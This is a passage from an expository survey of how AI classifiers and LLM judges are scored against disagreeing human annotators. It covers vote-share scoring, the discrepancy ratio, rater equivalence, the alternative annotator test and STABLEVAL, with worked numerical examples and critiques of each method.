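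Simulated experts can also exaggerate the differences between methods. In another test in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, simulated experts had heavily overlapping knowledge. The accuracy of the Mozannar-Sontag approach, extended to several experts, fell from 81.5% with eight experts to 71.2% with 32, while the paper's own method stayed near 92%. On the real CIFAR-10H answers, the older approach stayed near 95.6%, less than one point behind. (The experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether the image network was trained from the start or fixed in advance.)

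Zhang and colleagues tested their system with simulated and real experts. Its largest advantage over the next best method, 7.7 percentage points, came on photographs with simulated experts, each of whom was always right about some kinds of object and wrong half the time about the others. The system can choose a particular expert, which is especially useful with experts like these. On four tests with real annotators, the advantage was between 1.0 and 2.8 points. These figures average accuracy over different divisions of the workload. On two other collections with simulated experts, the advantage was about one point, so simulation does not always inflate it.

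Even real recorded answers may not reflect how people answer when they work with a model. The annotators saw an ordinary mix of cases, whereas a deferral system might give them only difficult ones for hours. *Classification Under Human Assistance* notes that a person's answers within one session may be correlated, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* mentions fatigue. To measure these effects, researchers need to observe people working with the system.

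### Showing that a team beats both of its members

A convincing comparison needs different votes for the reference label and the human answers. With five votes per case, three can set the reference and one of the other two can serve as the human answer. If mistakes are independent and η(x) is below one half, this split prevents the false reversals in the examples above. It cannot remove mistakes that the reference panel shares with the model or the person being tested, so trusted labels for a sample of cases are still useful.

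The test should also follow named experts, meaning people whose answers can be tracked from case to case. Otherwise it is unclear which human member the team has beaten. One of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used contains labels from three pathologists with accuracies of 88%, 91% and 99%. A team that was right 95% of the time would beat their average of 92.7%, but a hospital would do better by sending every case to the third pathologist. (That person's 99% could itself reflect own-vote bias, if their labels helped to set the reference.)

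Finally, the team's advantage needs an estimate of its uncertainty. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* reports that its CIFAR-10H accuracies typically vary by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points when training is repeated on the same human answers. It also reports repeating the experiment with five different draws of those answers. Neither kind of repetition measures how much the result depends on which cases were in the test.

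For a team of one model and one person, that uncertainty is easy to calculate. The team differs from the person only on cases it left to the model, and from the model only on cases it deferred. Suppose a test has 2,000 cases:

| Comparison | Only the team right | Only the member right | Team's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the person, on 1,200 cases left to the model | 60 | 36 | 1.2 points | 0.2 to 2.2 |
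| Against the model, on 800 deferred cases | 110 | 30 | 4.0 points | 2.9 to 5.1 |

The standard error of each advantage is roughly the square root of the number of cases on which exactly one of the two is right, divided by 2,000. Both intervals must lie above zero to support the claim that the team beats both members. Here they do, but the advantage over the person could be very small. With a quarter as many cases and the same proportions, the first interval would include zero.

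Many tests are smaller still. *Classification Under Human Assistance* kept 40% of each collection for testing, so the test set from one collection of 400 images had only 160. With a human error rate of 15%, the measured rate on 160 images has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. These calculations also treat the person as fixed. A test with three pathologists can show that a system worked well with those three, but it gives little evidence of how much the benefit would vary among other pathologists.

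## Scoring systems without reducing the votes to one label

The simplest way to score a system without choosing a reference label is to give each answer its vote share. If three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, a system that agrees scores 0.6 and one that disagrees scores 0.4. Majority scoring would give them 1 and 0. Choosing the less popular label lowers the score by only 0.2 on a three-to-two split, compared with 0.6 on a four-to-one split and a full point on a unanimous case.

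This can reverse a ranking. Suppose five people label each of ten tweets, and they are unanimous on four and split three to two on the other six. System A gives the majority label only on the unanimous tweets, and system B only on the split ones:

| | Majority scoring | Vote-share scoring |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 64% |
| System B | 60% | 36% |

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend vote-share scoring in two situations. In the first, no correct label exists, so the value of an answer is the share of people who agree with it. The label of one randomly chosen annotator gives an unbiased estimate of that share, and averaging over several annotators makes the estimate more precise. Scoring against the majority vote gives a biased estimate. For example, if 60% of people would call each comment in a collection a violation, a system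 that always says "violation" agrees with 60% of them, but its score against the majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows.

In the second situation, a correct label exists but obvious mistakes do more harm than borderline ones. For example, a hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for missing one that 60% would have caught. Users also seem to judge obvious mistakes more harshly. Papenmeier and colleagues showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers. Three of the classifiers had the same accuracy, 73%, but people rated it lower when the mistakes were on sentences that humans find easy.

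If a correct label exists and all mistakes are equally bad, a system should be scored against the correct label. Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel, however large, is a reliable substitute, and that a panel of three can reverse the ranking of two systems that a single annotator's labels rank correctly. They consider such settings uncommon, but classifying galaxies by shape is one example. A distant galaxy has a shape even if volunteers can't see it, and a wrong label is equally wrong when most volunteers chose it.

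### What vote shares reward

Vote-share scoring always gives the most popular label the most credit, so a system gets the highest possible score by choosing the majority label on every case, just as it would under majority scoring. If 70% of people mistake a joke for hate speech, the wrong answer scores 0.7 and the right one 0.3. A system is still penalized for being right when most people are wrong, though less than under majority scoring.

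Crediting a system by vote share doesn't reward it for reporting how people are divided. Suppose a system gives each label a probability, and its credit is the sum of each probability times that label's vote share. On a three-to-two split, a system that reports 60% and 40% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that is certain of the majority label earns 0.6. Logarithmic loss does reward the first system. Its average loss over the five votes is 0.67, compared with 1.85 for a system that gives the majority label 99%.

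That loss has problems too. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of ways to model disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite work showing that the loss can lack symmetry and penalise errors unfairly. If the votes are unanimous and the system gives their label 60%, the loss is 0.51. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the votes split 60 to 40 and the system is certain, the loss is infinite.

A vote-share score is hard to interpret alone because the highest possible score depends on how much people disagree, from 100% on unanimous cases to 60% on three-to-two splits. Scoring the annotators by the same rule solves this, as long as each annotator's own vote is left out of their score. On a three-to-two split, four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree, so the annotators score 40% on average. A system that gives the majority label scores 60%.

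### The discrepancy ratio

Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, compare a model's distance from human annotators with the annotators' distance from each other. With two labels, a simple version of this idea is

(rate at which the model disagrees with an annotator) / (rate at which two annotators disagree)

A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the annotators than they are to each other. On the three-to-two split, a model that gives the majority label has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. When there are many cases, both rates are averaged across them. Daks and colleagues show that, with two labels, their metric needs only aggregate statistics, not the individual votes.

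This comparison avoids own-vote bias. Suppose people err on 30% of cases and a model errs on 25%, all independently. The model disagrees with a person on 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 40% of cases, and two people disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. The ratio is 0.95, so the model correctly comes out slightly ahead. When the reference was a three-vote majority that included the people's own votes, the same model appeared 14.8 percentage points worse than they did.

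The ratio assumes that the annotators represent the wider pool and don't share mistakes. On jokes that 70% of people misread, two people disagree 42% of the time. A model that always makes the common mistake disagrees with 30% of people, so its ratio is 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71. A model that is always right disagrees with 70% of people, so its ratio is 0.7 / 0.42 ≈ 1.67. Daks and colleagues report that on two medical imaging tasks their models exceeded even the best human experts in the data. By this measure, that means the models agreed with the experts unusually well, but not necessarily that they were right more often.

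*Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a version based on agreement, so a value above 1 means the model agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other. It measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and passes each kappa through an S-shaped function before averaging, which compresses the differences. If the model's kappa with each annotator is 0.6 and the annotators' kappa with each other is 0.4, the ratio is only 1.08.

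### How many people a system is worth

Resnick and colleagues ask how many people it would take to match a system. They first called this number *survey equivalence* and now call it *rater equivalence*. It is the smallest x for which

(expected score of a panel of x people) ≥ (expected score of the system)

with both scored against somebody outside the panel. Plotting the panel's score against its size gives a *power curve*, and straight lines between whole numbers allow fractions. A system worth 1.96 people, for example, matches a panel that has two people on 96% of cases and one on the rest.

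Suppose that on each case 70% of the pool prefers one label, which varies from case to case, and that the score is the rate of agreement with another random person. Panels decide by majority vote and settle ties with a coin toss.

| Panel size | Panel picks the popular label | Agreement with another person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |

A system that picks the popular label on 80% of cases agrees with another person 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A panel of four does no better than a panel of three because four votes can tie, so the system scores between a panel of four and a panel of five, and its rater equivalence is about 4.3. A system that always picks the popular label agrees with another person 70% of the time. No finite panel reaches that score, so the system's rater equivalence is infinite, even if the popular label is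 wrong every time.

In practice, the panel and the person who scores it must come from the same limited set of votes. With five votes per case, the largest panel researchers can test has four people, so they could only report that the system in the example is worth at least four. The result also depends on how the panel combines its votes, because a poor method weakens the panel and makes the system look better. Resnick and colleagues therefore provide a method that uses the votes on all cases to estimate how likely the next person is to choose each label, and prove that it is the best possible under the logarithmic loss.

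Their model treats each vote on a case as an independent draw from that case's distribution, regardless of who cast it. A rater equivalence of 4.3 therefore refers to raters drawn at random from the pool, and the five best raters in the pool might do much better than five random ones.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a statistical test for whether a language model can replace human annotators. It compares the model with one named person at a time:

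1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana.
2. On each case, find the share of the other annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as Ana.
3. Let ρ(model) be the fraction of cases on which the model's share is at least as high as Ana's, and ρ(Ana) the fraction on which hers is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ(model) > ρ(Ana) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human labels.
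5. Repeat for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. These values are large enough for a worse annotator to pass. Suppose a model matches the other annotators better than an expert does on ten of 100 cases, worse on 18, and equally well on 72. Then ρ(model) is 0.82 and ρ(expert) is 0.90. The difference is 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.053, which puts it 2.3 standard errors below the allowance of 0.2. If the same holds for all three experts on a panel, the test counts the model as beating each of them, even though each matched the other annotators better than the model did.

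The test also favours the majority label. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority label has an advantage probability of 1, meaning it is always at least as close to the other annotators as the annotator it would replace. They assume that the annotators' collective answers approximate the truth, so their test can't detect mistakes that the annotators share.

They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases. On nine of the ten datasets in their experiments, at least one of six language models passed with some choice of prompt. The dataset must show which annotator gave each label, and each annotator must have labeled enough cases for a separate test. Many datasets don't meet these conditions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *AltRA-Test* that 11 of their 20 datasets were unsuitable for this test and a similar one.

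Their replacement needs several votes per case but not the annotators' identities. It repeatedly resamples the cases, draws a small panel of human votes for each, and replaces one of those votes with the model's. The model passes if agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is not much lower on the mixed panels than on the all-human ones. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement on the mixed panels must be above 0.56. The model must stay within the allowed rise in at least 95% of the resamples.

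Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models, which passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Using the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised the number to 95, but trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. In many of the passing cases, the model raised agreement, but repeating the annotators' common mistakes would also raise it.

The test replaces one vote on each panel. Replacing two votes with the same model's answer would raise agreement further, because the two copies would always match, but the second copy would add no information.

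### Uncertain diagnoses

None of these comparisons estimates how likely each label is to be correct, but other methods do, and they use those probabilities in the score. These methods are most clearly needed in medicine, where an unsure doctor may list several possible conditions (a differential diagnosis). The standard way to evaluate AI systems in dermatology combines several doctors' lists into a single label, which discards each doctor's doubt and the disagreement between doctors. Stutz and colleagues (2023) show that ignoring these uncertainties makes estimates of a model's performance too optimistic.

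Suppose the doctors' lists for a rash imply a 50% chance of eczema, 30% of psoriasis and 20% of a fungal infection. The combined label would be eczema, so a model that predicts eczema gets full credit, even though it has only a 50% chance of being right. A model that predicted the most likely condition in many such cases would score 100% but be right about half the time. Its score is inflated because the combined label is also the most likely condition, whether or not the patient has it.

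A simpler precaution is to report accuracy separately for cases with different levels of expert agreement. *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (2026) recommends this especially when overall performance is below 80%. When two doctors disagree about whether a disease is present, a random guess always matches one of them, so these cases can hide a large difference between a good system and a poor one.

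### Posterior credit

STABLEVAL is a method for ranking AI systems from human judgements of their answers. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the Dawid-Skene model to estimate the probability γ(c) that a response belongs to each level of quality c, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The response's credit is

Σ γ(c) × v(c)

where v(c) is the value of each level, for example 0, 0.5 and 1. A system's score is its average credit. If a response has a 10% chance of being incorrect, 30% of being partly correct and 60% of being correct, its credit is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75. Choosing the most probable level first, which is how the paper uses Dawid-Skene for comparison, would give it 1.

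The aim is a ranking that doesn't depend on which annotators happened to take part. To measure this, Bonagiri and colleagues rank the systems using all annotators, R, and again using a random subset of them, R′. *Ranking stability* is the average of

τ(ranking from R, ranking from R′)

over the possible subsets of a given size. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order (the paper uses a version that also handles ties). With six systems there are 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (14 − 1) / 15 ≈ 0.87. Stability says nothing about accuracy. Ranking systems alphabetically has a perfect stability of 1.

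The paper applies three methods to four datasets. The last three columns show how much a system's rank typically varied, as a standard deviation, when some annotators were left out. Lower values mean the rank was more stable.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
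| QAGS, factual accuracy of summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was the most stable method only on MT-Bench, and even there it put the six systems in the same order as majority voting. ConvAbuse and QAGS are weak tests, because each compares only two systems. On MSLR, STABLEVAL was the least stable, but the dataset has only 39 responses and two annotators, and the Dawid-Skene model needs at least three annotators.

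In simulations, STABLEVAL and Dawid-Skene had the same stability to three decimal places, between 0.989 and 0.992, compared with 0.985 to 0.988 for majority voting. Dawid-Skene's scores were the most accurate in every setting. STABLEVAL's scores were not consistently more accurate than majority voting's, although the paper says they were. With three labels per response, the mean squared error was 0.0057 for STABLEVAL, 0.0048 for majority voting and 0.0036 for Dawid-Skene. STABLEVAL was clearly more accurate than majority voting when many annotators were adversarial. With 40% of them adversarial, its error was 0.0055, compared with 0.0084 for majority voting.

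### Testing the stability guarantee

Bonagiri and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. They argue that if the annotator model is right and the method recovers its parameters, then with enough cases the scores will stop depending on which annotators took part. The ranking of systems will therefore be stable too, unless systems are tied.

The argument fails even if we know every annotator's error rate exactly. STABLEVAL uses one overall frequency of correct responses for all systems, and when there are few votes, it pulls each response's credit towards that frequency. Suppose half of all responses are correct, a correct response is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and annotators are independently right 80% of the time. The expected scores are then:

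| Votes per response | System A, correct on 70% | System B, correct on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% | 42.8% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 66.2% | 33.8% |

Using three votes per response instead of five lowers A's score by three percentage points, however many responses there are. A and B stay in the same order because both have the same number of votes. But if system C, which is correct on 62% of responses, had five votes per response and A had only one, C would score 59.7% and A 57.2%, even though A is better. Estimating a separate frequency of correct responses for each system would fix this particular problem.

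The guarantee also fails if annotators share mistakes. Suppose three of five annotators approve of a response whenever it is long, and the other two whenever it is correct. One system writes longer answers and another writes more accurate ones. The model fits the votes best by following the larger group, so the full panel ranks the system with longer answers first. In three of the ten possible panels of three, the two annotators who judge by correctness are the larger group and the ranking reverses. Stability is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and more cases won't improve it. If all five judged by length, stability would be perfect and the ranking would still be wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption may not hold when annotators have correlated biases or influence each other.

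Their claim about majority voting is also too strong. They state that its stability is below 1 whenever a single vote decides the majority label of at least one response. But if one system is right on 90% of 1,000 responses and another on 10%, changing one label can't reverse their order. The proof sketch relies on the scores being close, but the claim omits this condition.

### More votes or more cases

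Suppose a project can collect 3,000 votes to find out which of two models is more accurate. The models give different answers on 10% of cases, and the better one is right on 60% of those, so its true lead is two percentage points. Annotators err independently 20% of the time.

| Design | Errors in the reference label | Measured lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cases, one vote each | 20.0% | 1.2 points | 2.1 |
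| 1,000 cases, three votes each | 10.4% | 1.6 points | 1.6 |

Collecting one vote per case gives stronger evidence of which model is better than collecting three, although three votes give cleaner labels and a more accurate estimate of the better model's lead. This assumes that new cases cost nothing beyond their labels and that the annotators' mistakes don't favour either model.

The best balance between the number of cases and the number of votes per case depends on what the project is meant to measure. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that about 1,000 votes in total can give highly reproducible results if the number per case suits the chosen metric, and that a poor balance can make conclusions unreliable even with a larger budget. According to the news site DIGIT, the same study found that measuring accuracy against the majority may benefit more from extra cases,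 while capturing the full range of opinion requires more people per case.

Case-level human error is in the second group. With one vote per case, nobody can tell whether people err 20% of the time on every case, or always err on 20% of the cases and never on the rest.

Even when three votes give a good majority label, they may be far too few to estimate human error on each case. If people independently err 10% of the time on a case with two possible labels, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. But the share of wrong votes has a standard error of 17 percentage points, and reducing that to five points takes 36 votes.

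### Removing votes that seem redundant

Some projects save money by skipping votes that probably won't change the majority label. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predict which votes will dissent from the majority and cancel them before anyone casts them. They tested this on about a million recorded answers to yes-or-no questions about people in street scenes, such as whether a figure was a human being and whether it was on a bicycle. Annotators dissented 4.2% of the time, and the main predictors of dissent were the image and the annotator.

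The method keeps every vote while a question has fewer than three votes or at least 20% of them dissent. Otherwise, it cancels votes with a high predicted risk of dissent. In a simulation on the recorded answers, this removed 35% of the votes and saved about 92 hours of work, while leaving more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. The F1 score, which balances missed and false "yes" labels, was 0.997 against the original majority labels. Cancelling votes at random preserved those labels less well for the same amount of work.

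These results measure how well the method preserves the majority label, whether or not that label is correct. Removing likely dissenters rarely changes the label, because most of their votes would have gone against it. If the majority was wrong, the method tends to remove the people who were right. Liao and colleagues accept that dissenting answers can contain useful information, but they treat the majority label as the one the platform needs.

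Besides leaving fewer votes, the method can make human error look lower than it is. Suppose 20% of the planned votes on a question would dissent from the majority, and the method cancels 60% of those and 10% of the others. Of every 100 planned votes, it keeps eight dissents and 72 majority votes. Cancelling a fifth of the votes therefore halves the apparent error, from 20% to 10%, although the annotators are no more accurate.

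The safeguards don't prevent this. A single dissent among three, four or five votes is at least 20% of them, so until a question has six votes, the method cancels votes only where everyone has agreed so far. Those questions need more votes to distinguish a low error rate from chance agreement. The remaining votes also come disproportionately from people who tend to agree with the majority, so they are weaker evidence about whoever will be on duty later. A project that wants both the savings and an estimate of human error could choose a random sample of cases in advance and collect every planned vote on them.
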